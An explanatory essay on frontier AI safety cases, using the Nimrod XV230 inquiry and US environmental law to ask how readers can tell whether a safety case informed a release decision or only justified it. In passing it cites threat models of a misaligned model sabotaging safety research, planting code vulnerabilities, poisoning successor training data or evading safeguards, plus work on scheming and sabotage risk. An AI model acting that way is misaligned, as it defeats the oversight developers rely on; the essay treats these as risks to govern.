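# Whether frontier AI safety cases guide decisions or justify them

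## What is a safety case, and whom is it written for?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and railways, offshore oil and gas, military aviation and, more recently, self-driving cars have followed. Under older regulation, regulators mostly checked whether a design obeyed the rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s persuaded critics that a company could obey every rule without examining whether the whole system was safe. With a safety case, the company's engineers must argue that the whole system is safe, and a reviewer presumes it unsafe until convinced. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence.

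Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been applying the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written safety cases, or something close to them, into their company policies. It is uncertain whether this will work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) found little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the older industries, though most practitioners think they do. A bad safety case can also do harm, as with the British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, which had been judged safe in its safety case.

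### The four parts, in one example

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, evidence and arguments. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, and the scope sets which system and conditions of use the case covers. The evidence consists of observable facts such as test results, and the arguments explain why those facts are sufficient reason to think the system meets the objectives. A safety case has to make a claim about outcomes, namely that the risk is acceptable. It isn't enough to describe a process ("we ran the best available tests") or a product ("the design follows the standard").

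Their sketch for a frontier model shows how the parts fit together. The scope describes the system, a neural network with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use through an online interface. It also covers an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to staff. Finally, it includes an expiry condition. The case allows for a year's gains from better prompting and tooling, and for some further training, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. The objective is to show that the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 10⁻⁷ per year, or one in ten million.

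This is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried. The developer names a set of capability "red lines" and shows that the model crosses none of them. The argument requires roughly the following claims, each with its own evidence.

1. Every route from this model to a thousand deaths runs through at least one of the listed capabilities. The evidence is a report on how the developer searched for risks and who outside the company verified the search.
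2. A model that stays below the red lines adds less than the tolerated probability of such an event. The evidence is a record of the experts consulted and what they concluded.
3. This model is below every line. The evidence is a set of capability tests and a report from external red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.
4. The model will stay below the lines for as long as the case is in force. The evidence is a forecast of how much users and developers can improve the model after release.

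No test can observe a rate of one in ten million per year. The number therefore depends on whether the search for risks was complete and whether the experts drew the lines in the right places, both of which are matters of judgment. Test scores are evidence only about which side of those lines this model falls on. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound.

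Safety case writers can easily let test results stand in for reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the older field of safety assurance, found this in a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The template places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

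An inability argument also stops working once a model crosses a red line. Its developer then has to argue that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, that the model reliably chooses not to, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues judged that no well-established methods existed for supporting any of these arguments, but developers have had to start making them anyway. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's plan for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons relies on classifiers that guard against dangerous uses, on access controls, and on continual attempts to break both, so a safety case for such a model is mostly about its safeguards.

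### Three documents that resemble a safety case

A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. A safety case concerns one system, and its writers must show that the company followed its framework and explain why following it makes the risk acceptable.

A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines system cards as descriptions of a system's properties and risk profile. Such a description can contain all the evidence a safety case needs without making the argument. The distinction isn't always clear, because Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already make inability arguments implicitly.

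Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall catastrophic risk from its models. The report covers every model the company has released, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the research institute GovAI, a Risk Report goes further than a system card because Anthropic must assess the overall risk and give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy. This makes it closer to a safety case than a system card is, although it covers many models at once.

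### Four decisions, and when they arise

A developer makes at least four decisions about a model that a safety case could inform. In the usual order, they are:

1. Whether to start a training run. There is no model to test yet, so the case has to rest on forecasts of what the model will be able to do and on planned precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.
2. Whether to use the model inside the company, which the field calls internal deployment. Staff may have it write code, generate training data for its successors, or run safety tests on other models.
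3. Whether to release it to the public, to whom, and with which safeguards.
4. Whether to keep it in use as people discover new jailbreaks (ways of getting round its safeguards) or as the developer adds tools and further training.

Development and internal use can overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account that its staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its development.

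Developers publish system cards when they release a model. That may be soon enough to inform the decision to release, provided that someone in charge read a draft first, but it is too late for earlier decisions. A developer who discovers at release that a model knows too much about pathogens cannot filter the training data without training again. Internal use can also cause harm months before the system card is published. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model working on AI research could manipulate safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code, or poison the data that trains the next model.

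Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that commercial incentives may keep a growing number there permanently. Those models would never get a release-time document. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. But Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases.

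Anthropic's policy partly closes this gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, and its next Risk Report must review decisions on internal use made since the previous one. These requirements help outsiders hold the company to account. They do not prove that anyone wrote down an argument before staff began using the model, though an unpublished assessment may well exist.

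Safety engineers in other industries would find it rather strange for a safety case to begin at release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because test planes haven't crashed. They fault the AI literature for concentrating on deployment. They also object to splitting the work into separate cases, such as the "pretraining safety case" that Hilton, Buhl and colleagues propose in *Safety Cases*, because choices made in training and choices made at release depend on each other. A single case that the developer starts when planning the training run and revises at each later decision would preserve those connections and, like separate cases, be ready when a particular decision comes up. Buhl and colleagues recommend this, with early sketches and updates after release.

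### Three uses and their readers

Buhl and colleagues describe three uses for safety cases inside a company that regulates itself. One is to inform major decisions, with executives and boards as the readers. One team writes the case, another reviews it, and senior management considers the result before deciding. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for Britain's AI Security Institute, shows the process as a loop in which either the red team or the decision-maker can reject the case and return it to the writer with comments. The review could hardly change anything if the case couldn't be sent back.

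Executives need a case they can understand well enough to challenge. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, fear that this understanding is declining. Companies are in a hurry, and AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent, so the existence of a safety case no longer shows that anyone understood the risk. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker complete a personal statement, backed by evidence that he or she can explain, reason from, predict with, challenge and revise the argument. The statement would also list what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters. The researchers worked out what such a statement could contain for an invented robotics company but have not yet tried its tests of understanding on decision-makers.

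A safety case can also help engineers and incident responders manage risk over time. The institute's researchers give the example of a jailbreak that appears on social media. The response team opens the safety case from the time of release, checks whether it covers this possibility, and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough. An engineering team might consult the same case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing a bank. These readers need more detail than a board summary would provide, and they need to be able to trace which claims no longer hold if one safeguard fails.

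The remaining use is to build trust outside the company, among businesses that build on the model, users and governments. A regulator might collect safety cases to learn how the industry works or to judge whether a developer has met its legal duties, and it needs enough information to check the claims. Members of the public need something they can understand without specialist training. The institute's researchers thought safety cases were most useful for internal decisions for the time being, and saw publication as a future step. Some of that publication has now begun, with Risk Reports.

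### One document, several readers

Buhl and colleagues point out that many companies in aerospace and self-driving cars use their safety cases for all three purposes. Combining them is awkward, though, because what one reader needs can harm or mislead another. An executive about to approve a release ought to find the weakest point of the argument on the first page. If the company publishes that page, critics can use it against the company and attackers may be able to exploit it. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of safeguards could help adversaries, or the models themselves, evade those safeguards, and that a company that admits to running its models with little human oversight may attract unwelcome attention. They recommend high-level summaries for the public and fuller accounts for regulators and trusted third parties. This solves most of the security problem, but they concede that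 a regulator may still dislike what it reads.

In practice, the "one document" often exists in several versions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy base their decision on a full Risk Report with internal criticism attached, which then goes to the board and an oversight trust. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted one. The public gets a version from which the company may remove trade secrets or dangerous details, provided that it discloses each removal. In February, Anthropic (2026) also published the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Such redactions may be reasonable, but they mean that outsiders judge a text that may differ from the one the decision-makers had, usually without seeing the internal criticism.

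A safety case is a decision tool if decision-makers use it before they decide and it could change their decision. It is a legitimation document if its main effect is to make a decision acceptable to outsiders, whatever part it played in the decision. One document may serve both functions. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as ordinary, since written justification supports the decision and also signals compliance to regulators. Charnock and colleagues note research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit, so publication can also improve the internal work.

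But the two functions can also conflict. A company that knows it will publish its safety case has a reason to soften doubts that its own board should hear in full, and a company that has already decided can still commission a careful and persuasive argument. The published text might look much the same in either case, so reading it will seldom be enough to tell whether it guided the decision or was written afterwards to defend it.

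## How did the Nimrod safety case come to call an unsafe aircraft safe?

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), derived from the De Havilland Comet airliner. XV230, the first to join the RAF, entered service on 2 October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet that concluded the aircraft was safe.

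Most of what the public knows about the Nimrod safety case comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a two-year inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. The inquiry had no statutory powers and worked from Ministry of Defence premises, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, considers its independence beyond doubt because Haddon-Cave criticised people by name. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, accepted responsibility and apologised for failings in its own work.

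### An aircraft with a good record and a hot pipe

The Review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to design flaws that the manufacturers introduced over twenty years. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air between the engines. Its successor, British Aerospace, added another hot-air duct in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. From then on, fuel that leaked or overflowed could reach pipework at around 400 degrees in a compartment low in the fuselage. The crew could not enter it in flight, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

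The fleet flew for decades without a catastrophe of this kind. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed nobody, which Haddon-Cave treats as "normalisation of deviance". The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined that phrase in her study of the Challenger space shuttle to describe how an organisation comes to accept a fault because it has not yet caused a disaster.

In 1998 a team from the RAF's flight safety inspectorate warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of an old aircraft. The Review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, records that officials dismissed this as "crew-room level, emotive comment". The same year a government defence review led to years of reorganisation, including a target to cut military logistics costs by 20% in five years. The replacement aircraft ran late, so the ministry had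 to keep Nimrods flying past their planned retirement, while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased their workload.

### Four years of work and one warm afternoon

Work on the safety case began in April 2001, and in September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry unit that managed the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

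The safety case the ministry held when XV230 caught fire cost more than £400,000, and work on it ended in March 2005, according to the Review as Pennington quotes it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* gives a figure of more than £3 million, but that is for consultants' fees on a later document, "Nimrod Safety Case 2".

The core of such a case is a list of hazards. For each one, analysts judge how likely and how severe it is, decide whether existing precautions are enough, and either close the entry or recommend a change. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had settled whether they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk rating. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot ducts, was in both groups.

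Haddon-Cave writes that the safety case missed the key dangers. The analysts had numbered and listed one of them, H73, but had failed to work out how bad it was. A careful reader of the reports could have asked why a potential cause of losing the aircraft was still open.

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved, many with only a vague recommendation for further work, and nobody at the meetings asked. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

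The project team then had to rate the hazards that BAE Systems had left over, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, later said that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have required further action. The Review found the basis for the "improbable" grade manifestly inadequate.

In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The rupture bore directly on how probable a duct fire was, but according to Human Factors 101, nobody considered what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

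*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the fire aboard XV230. Within 90 seconds of finishing a mid-air refuelling, the crew had two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute, and within two minutes a crew member could see flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet.

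Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This can't be proved, but the case for it is strong. He considered three possible sources of the fuel: an overflow during refuelling, which he thought most likely, a leak from a coupling, and a coupling damaged by a failing duct. In all three, the fuel caught fire on the same hot pipework, so a team that had dealt properly with hazard H73 would not have needed to know where the fuel would come from.

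### How each safeguard failed

Haddon-Cave found a general assumption beneath all of this that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Decades without a fatal duct fire do show that such fires are uncommon, but they cannot show that the risk is acceptably low. The aircraft and its use had also changed over that time, as engineers added the extra duct and the refuelling equipment, the parts aged, and the RAF used the fleet harder. Human Factors 101 adds that someone studying past incidents the day before the Challenger disaster, or the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, could have concluded that the shuttle or the platform was safe.

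The assumption that the Nimrod was already safe also turned writing the safety case into a search for supporting documents. The engineers spent much of their effort locating design data from decades earlier, which Haddon-Cave called archaeology. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York whose concerns he shared, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the case that the designers should have written. For an old system, they thought engineers should look for hazards, check the controls on each, and find where those controls fall short.

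The ministry gave most of this work to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Involving BAE made sense because it had the drawings, but its predecessor companies had made the design choices in question, so a frank analysis would have meant telling a customer that the company's own modifications could destroy the aircraft. Haddon-Cave blames the ministry just as much. Its project team delegated the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, failed to read the reports carefully and, in his phrase, "outsourced its thinking".

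*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* partly explains why this happened. Baber's team had to deliver savings, support aircraft in two wars and extend the fleet's life at the same time. He told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted this as an explanation but not as an excuse. He also rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he thought the problems were structural, cultural and procedural. One lesson of the case is that people who care about safety can still produce a document like this one.

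No one from RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took part in the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The crews and engineers at Kinloss flew and mended the aircraft, so they were best placed to say how often it leaked.

QinetiQ might have caught the problem, but it never clarified its role as independent adviser. Its representative at the critical handover meeting was inadequately briefed and asked no searching questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team had also failed to appoint an independent safety adviser properly. The manufacturer's expertise and an outside signature therefore reassured the ministry, although nobody had checked the substance of the work.

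That left the sign-off, but everybody treated the delivery of the reports as the end of the task. The wing commander who signed for the project team had, in the Review's words, "failed to check carefully and query what he was signing". BAE Systems' concealment made the mistake easier, but the officers had the reports and could have checked them. Haddon-Cave (2013) describes a ministry culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions, and such questions were hard to ask at a meeting about a finished product.

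No decision depended on whether the safety case found the aircraft safe. The RAF was already flying it and intended to continue. A serious safety case could have led the ministry to modify the ducts, install fire suppression or suspend in-flight refuelling, but no one had put those choices to the people reading the actual one. They needed a completed safety case and received it. By the definitions in the previous section, it was not a decision tool. It was not much of a legitimation document either, since it had hardly any audience outside the organisations that produced it, and it misled the people responsible for the aircraft more than anyone else.

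### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", meaning that an organisation declares a system safe in its documents while the real hazards go unmanaged. He thought the problem extended well beyond the Nimrod, and listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Kelly's 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?" had already listed seven traps, and Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about the railways some years earlier. The table sorts all these problems by what they damage.

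| What it damages | Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings | Kelly's seven traps | Evidence to Lord Cullen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance as the only aim; self-fulfilling arguments for safety | The apologetic safety case; the document as the goal | Compliance with regulations as the main motive |
| Content | Excessive length; obscure language; no priority for major hazards; archaeology; cost out of proportion to risk; no account of ageing | Approximation to the truth; routine, prescriptive cases; the illusion of pictures | Bureaucratic detail |
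| Authorship | Routine outsourcing; little or no input from operators | Too few people with the skill to challenge | Reliance on outside consultants |
| Use | Audits of process only; no updating or use after completion | Shelf-ware | Audits of the paper trail only |

Faults of purpose come first because they tend to produce the others. Haddon-Cave found safety cases that followed a format so mechanically that secretaries at consultancies had prepared some of them, and the answer was always the one the customer wanted. A subtler form is what Kelly called the "apologetic" safety case, whose writers know about a defect but argue that it doesn't matter, because nobody will pay for a redesign. Kelly said the biggest trap was making the document itself the aim. McDermid and Kelly suggested that safety cases should argue that the risks are under control and state where they are not, instead of arguing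 that the system is safe.

Length itself does harm, because in a very long document a trivial hazard takes up as much room as one that could bring down an aircraft, and the reader can't tell them apart. Haddon-Cave thought that consultants often wrote at length to justify their invoices and to give the report what he called a "thud factor". Safety cases for old aircraft also tended to describe the aircraft as designed, without its wear and corrosion.

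What happened at the Nimrod handover closely matches the kind of safety case Kelly calls an "approximation to the truth". Such a case includes the claim that every identified hazard has been acceptably dealt with, but refers the reader to a hazard log where the position is far less tidy. Other safety cases list routine details that never add up to an argument.

Kelly used the phrase "illusion of pictures" to warn that the number of boxes and colours in a diagram doesn't measure the quality of its reasoning. Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim in a box at the top and the supporting claims and evidence branching out below. This is useful because it makes the steps visible. But Haddon-Cave, who had seen diagrams yards long, warned that they can become self-fulfilling, because an engineer who starts with the conclusion may simply work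 downwards until there is something under it.

Haddon-Cave objected to safety cases written by consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft and might never have seen one of its type. Kelly was more concerned about the lack of critics. An organisation needs somebody who can build the argument and somebody else who can attack it, and too often it has only the first. Auditors checked that the procedure had been followed, and the finished case then went onto a shelf or into a database that front-line staff could not easily reach. Kelly called such cases "shelf-ware".

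Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London, which killed 31 people, had already heard about most of these problems. An assistant chief inspector of railways told him from personal experience that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Executives admitted they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions had been. The ministry could have read about these problems in Cullen's report, which came out in 2001, the year BAE Systems began work on the Nimrod safety case.

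These lists come from accident inquiries and from experts who had seen many poor safety cases, so they are better evidence of how safety cases fail than of how often they do. Sujan (2016) notes criticism that poor safety cases had contributed to accidents by encouraging a tick-box approach, and cites studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective for regulatory oversight. Nobody in these sources has counted the safety cases that led engineers to fix a problem in time, and such successes don't lead to accident inquiries.

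### Why Haddon-Cave kept the method

Haddon-Cave thought the ministry should keep using safety cases. In his 2017 speech he called them "invaluable" and said that, when used properly, they give a structure for analysing, anticipating and reducing risk. He wanted the ministry to bring them in-house, shorten them, and rename them "Risk Cases", so that the title would no longer imply in advance that a system was safe. In his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009) he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

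There is some tension in his position, because he also thought that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by lulling people into a false sense of security. The flaws were all in place by about 1989, twelve years before anybody started on the Nimrod safety case, and the RAF would presumably have kept flying the aircraft without one. To that extent the document was only a missed opportunity. But it also took up money and attention, and it gave hazard H73 an official rating of "Tolerable". An engineer who worried about the duct in 2005 would have had to argue against a signed assessment, and people might have worried more if there had been no assessment at all.

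McDermid and Kelly's advice helps distinguish a useful safety case from a dangerous one. They said the focus should be on decisions about whether to accept a risk and where to spend resources on reducing it. With that focus, a reader who finds an open hazard has to decide what to do about it. Lord Cullen had made much the same point when he called safety cases an aid to thinking and not an end in themselves.

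### What carries over to AI

Engineers wrote the Nimrod safety case after the aircraft had been in service for three decades. A frontier AI model is new, and the people who built it usually still work at the company, so its developer has no excuse for having to reconstruct the design from old records. The developer also has no thirty-year service record to cite, but it has released earlier models without catastrophe, and a team could easily assume the next one is safe for that reason. That would repeat the Nimrod inference from past service to safety, with much less data and about systems that change far more between versions.

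AI developers that write safety cases mostly write their own rather than outsourcing them, but this differs from the in-house work that Haddon-Cave recommended. He used "in-house" to mean the armed services and their regulator, who flew the aircraft and were responsible for the crews, and he specifically wanted the work taken away from industry. An AI company is the manufacturer and, when it runs the model for its customers, also the operator. Its authors have the knowledge that the consultants lacked, but they also have an interest in the outcome, as BAE Systems did.

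Feakins and colleagues think that the AI literature's focus on deployment could inadvertently lead safety cases into paper safety. They acknowledge that the researchers working on these cases test rigorously and do not set out to write confirmatory documents. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues read this as a version of the same worry, but reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case supports both sides, since it contained a great deal of material but most of it was evidence about the wrong thing.

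Publicity played little part in the Nimrod's failure. The ministry was not using its safety case to win over the press or reassure customers, and most of the people who maintained the aircraft had never heard of it. So the accident is no evidence that publishing a safety case corrupts it. A case that few people outside the project will see can be just as hollow if the people who commission it only need it to exist. Wider circulation might have helped, because an engineer at Kinloss who came across hazard H73 would have known what the compartment looked like.

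The lesson about independent advisers transfers most directly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents outside review as a way to counter the confirmation bias and conflicted incentives of developers who assess their own models. The Nimrod also had an outside reviewer, which was under contract and had the right to ask questions at the meeting. A developer that hires a reviewer needs to give it the full reports and enough time to read them, and be willing to delay the sign-off until it has answers to its questions.

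## How can a reader tell whether a safety case informed a decision or only justified it?

The text of a safety case seldom shows whether it affected a decision, so most of the evidence is in dates, meeting minutes, conditions, refusals and later revisions.

American environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before doing anything that will significantly affect the environment. The statement is not a safety case, because it doesn't have to show that the project is harmless, but agencies face the same temptation to choose first and write the reasons afterwards. The Council on Environmental Quality (1978) required all federal agencies to use the statements to assess proposals, "rather than justifying decisions already made". Its rules no longer apply, as the Council's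 *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed, but they are still a useful list of things an outsider can check.

### Timing and influence

A dispute over whale hunting shows why dates can be hard to interpret. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, wanted to resume hunting gray whales and needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court reconstructed what the government had done. In January 1996 an official at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) told colleagues by email that the agencies had agreed to support the tribe. In March NOAA signed an agreement to propose a quota. NOAA promised an environmental assessment only in July 1997, after a lawyer for the hunt's opponents complained that there wasn't one, and published a draft 28 days later. On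 13 October it signed a second agreement with the tribe, and on 17 October it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact. The commission met the next day and approved a quota.

The assessment came a day before the commission's meeting but almost 19 months after NOAA had promised its support. The judges ruled against the government by two votes to one, writing that an assessment must not be "a subterfuge designed to rationalize a decision already made". ICT News' *Court of appeals suspends Makah whaling* reported that the judges thought the earlier agreement could have biased the assessment, and that whaling had to stop until the government completed a new one.

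A safety case influenced a decision if a different safety case would have led to a different decision. It can only have done so if it existed before the decision-makers committed themselves, but many safety cases written in time still change nothing. The dates are checkable, but nobody can observe what executives would have done if their safety case had come out differently, so a reader has to infer influence from indirect evidence.

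The Ninth Circuit required the agency to evaluate its project objectively and in good faith while the choice was still open. It did not require officials to be impartial, and it noted that the law assumes an agency will be biased towards its own project and prescribes no particular result. That standard seems about right for an AI developer too, since nobody should expect a company to be neutral about releasing a model it has spent heavily on.

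The judges could see when NOAA had committed itself because they had its internal emails. The government gave the lower court 172 documents, 17 of them redacted, and the opponents found out about others through a freedom of information request. People who read an AI company's safety case usually have only what the company chose to publish, so they need tests that work with published information.

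### Dates and named decisions

The simplest test is whether the company finished the safety case before it made the decision. If it finished afterwards, the case can't have affected that decision. But it is hard to pick the right date for the decision. A company might complete the case on Tuesday and announce the model on Thursday, but have signed contracts with customers in the spring. For environmental impact statements, the US Council on Environmental Quality's rules barred agencies from taking any step that would limit their choice of reasonable alternatives until they had published a decision. Agencies also had to wait at least 90 days after announcing a draft statement, and 30 days after announcing the final one, before deciding, so that critics had time to object.

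Checking whether a safety case came before a release is an easy test to fake. A company can hurry out a case the day before a launch, or circulate an early draft that nobody reads and cite its date later. The test can also mislead when a case is published after the release, because executives may have received the text much earlier. For example, a company may publish a case three weeks late just because it spent those weeks removing trade secrets.

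A reader can also check whether the case names the decision it supports. Barrett and colleagues' method requires, before anyone starts, a named decision, an accountable person who will make it, and a statement of its purpose and of what happens if it is wrong. Without these, a company can attach the case to whatever it later decides to do. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* could not tell whether the case had played a part in a release decision or was a piece of research.

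Naming a decision in a safety case is weak evidence that the case informed it, because anyone can add that sentence afterwards. The evidence is stronger when the case is specific. "Safe to deploy" would fit almost any decision, but if the case covers release through an online interface to paying customers, with a particular monitoring system switched on, a reader can compare that with what the company did. A case that names no decision is not necessarily a bad sign, since researchers sometimes publish one to develop the method, without claiming that it decided anything.

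### Whether the answer could have been no

The US Council on Environmental Quality called the comparison of alternatives the heart of an environmental impact statement, and it required that taking no action be one of them. A safety case covers one system, so it has no natural place for such a comparison. But the people commissioning it can still state beforehand what result would count as a failure and how they would respond. If they never considered holding the model back, a favourable conclusion was the only one available, and the reader learns nothing from it.

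A reader can look for a threshold that the company published before it had the test results, reviewers with the authority to reject the case, and a stated consequence if the case fails. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers commit to not deploying future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. They warn that without capable reviewers, errors and confirmation bias can badly affect safety cases. Barrett and colleagues want the process to end in one of three verdicts on the decision-maker's understanding: sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

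A company can make a safety case look as if it informed the decision by setting the threshold where it already knows the model will pass, or by listing "do not release" as an option that nobody takes seriously. Changing a threshold after seeing the results is suspicious but can be legitimate, because early thresholds for dangerous capabilities are partly guesses and the tests may show that one was badly chosen. The reader then has to judge whether the company's explanation for the change would have persuaded someone who didn't want to release the model.

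A reader can find some evidence in the text of the safety case. Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for an argument that is coherent only because its writers left things out, and they say that post-hoc rationalisation is a typical source of it. They suggest that reviewers ask whether the writers excluded awkward facts, admitted doubts in one paragraph but neutralised them in the summary, or smoothed over disagreement among experts, and whether the argument works only because they drew the system's boundary narrowly. A safety case that passes these checks may still have been written after the decision, but one that fails them was probably not much use to anyone trying to decide.

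### Who had to reply

The Nimrod officers received the reports on their aircraft but did not have to respond to them. Under the Council's rules, the impact statement had to accompany the proposal through the agency's existing review process, and the agency then had to respond by publishing a short record of its decision. This record listed the alternatives, identified the one best for the environment, and explained how cost, technical considerations or national policy had affected the choice. The agency could still choose a more damaging option, but it had to do so openly.

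A safety case could come with a statement in which the executive who approves the release writes down the most serious weaknesses in the argument and the reasons for going ahead anyway. To write it, the executive would at least need to know what the weaknesses are. Ziosi and colleagues note that some regulation already requires companies to give their reasons for proceeding with deployment. Barrett and colleagues propose a personal statement that goes further. If the decision depends on something the decision-maker doesn't understand, he or she would have to learn enough to understand it, explain why it is reasonable to rely on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

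Staff or a language model can draft an executive's reply to a safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest having decision-makers defend the case without automated assistance, which is harder to delegate. A missing written reply doesn't prove inattention, because in a small company the executive may have argued with the safety team for two weeks and written nothing down. Outsiders can't distinguish that from inattention, and the company is at fault if they assume the worst.

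### Conditions, refusals and revisions

Haddon-Cave shared the view of the York engineers McDermid and Kelly that no system is absolutely safe and that organisations normally release systems with limitations. So a reader should be wary of unconditional approval. Conditions are especially informative when they address a weakness in the case. For example, testers might find that a filter works poorly in some languages, and the company might withhold the model from users of those languages until it has fixed the filter. That restriction is hard to explain unless someone read the test results and acted on them.

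In Barrett and colleagues' small trial with an invented robotics company, the safety case changed the decision twice. The team first proposed using an AI model throughout the company, but found objections they couldn't answer and narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for product developers. They ended with a less critical decision, to invest in better controls and gather evidence for a possible later deployment. But this was role-play by a team of four over twelve weeks, with no customers waiting and no competitor about to launch, so it shows how a safety case can influence a decision more than how often that happens.

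Refusing a project is stronger evidence that a safety case informed the decision than attaching conditions to it, because refusing means giving up more. But a company can refuse a product that it was going to cancel anyway, or impose conditions that its engineers had always planned to meet. A condition that nobody monitors is also weak evidence. The Council's rules required agencies to carry out the conditions they had committed to and, on request, to publish the results of any monitoring. A later section covers whether safety assessments have stopped or changed a training run or a release at AI companies.

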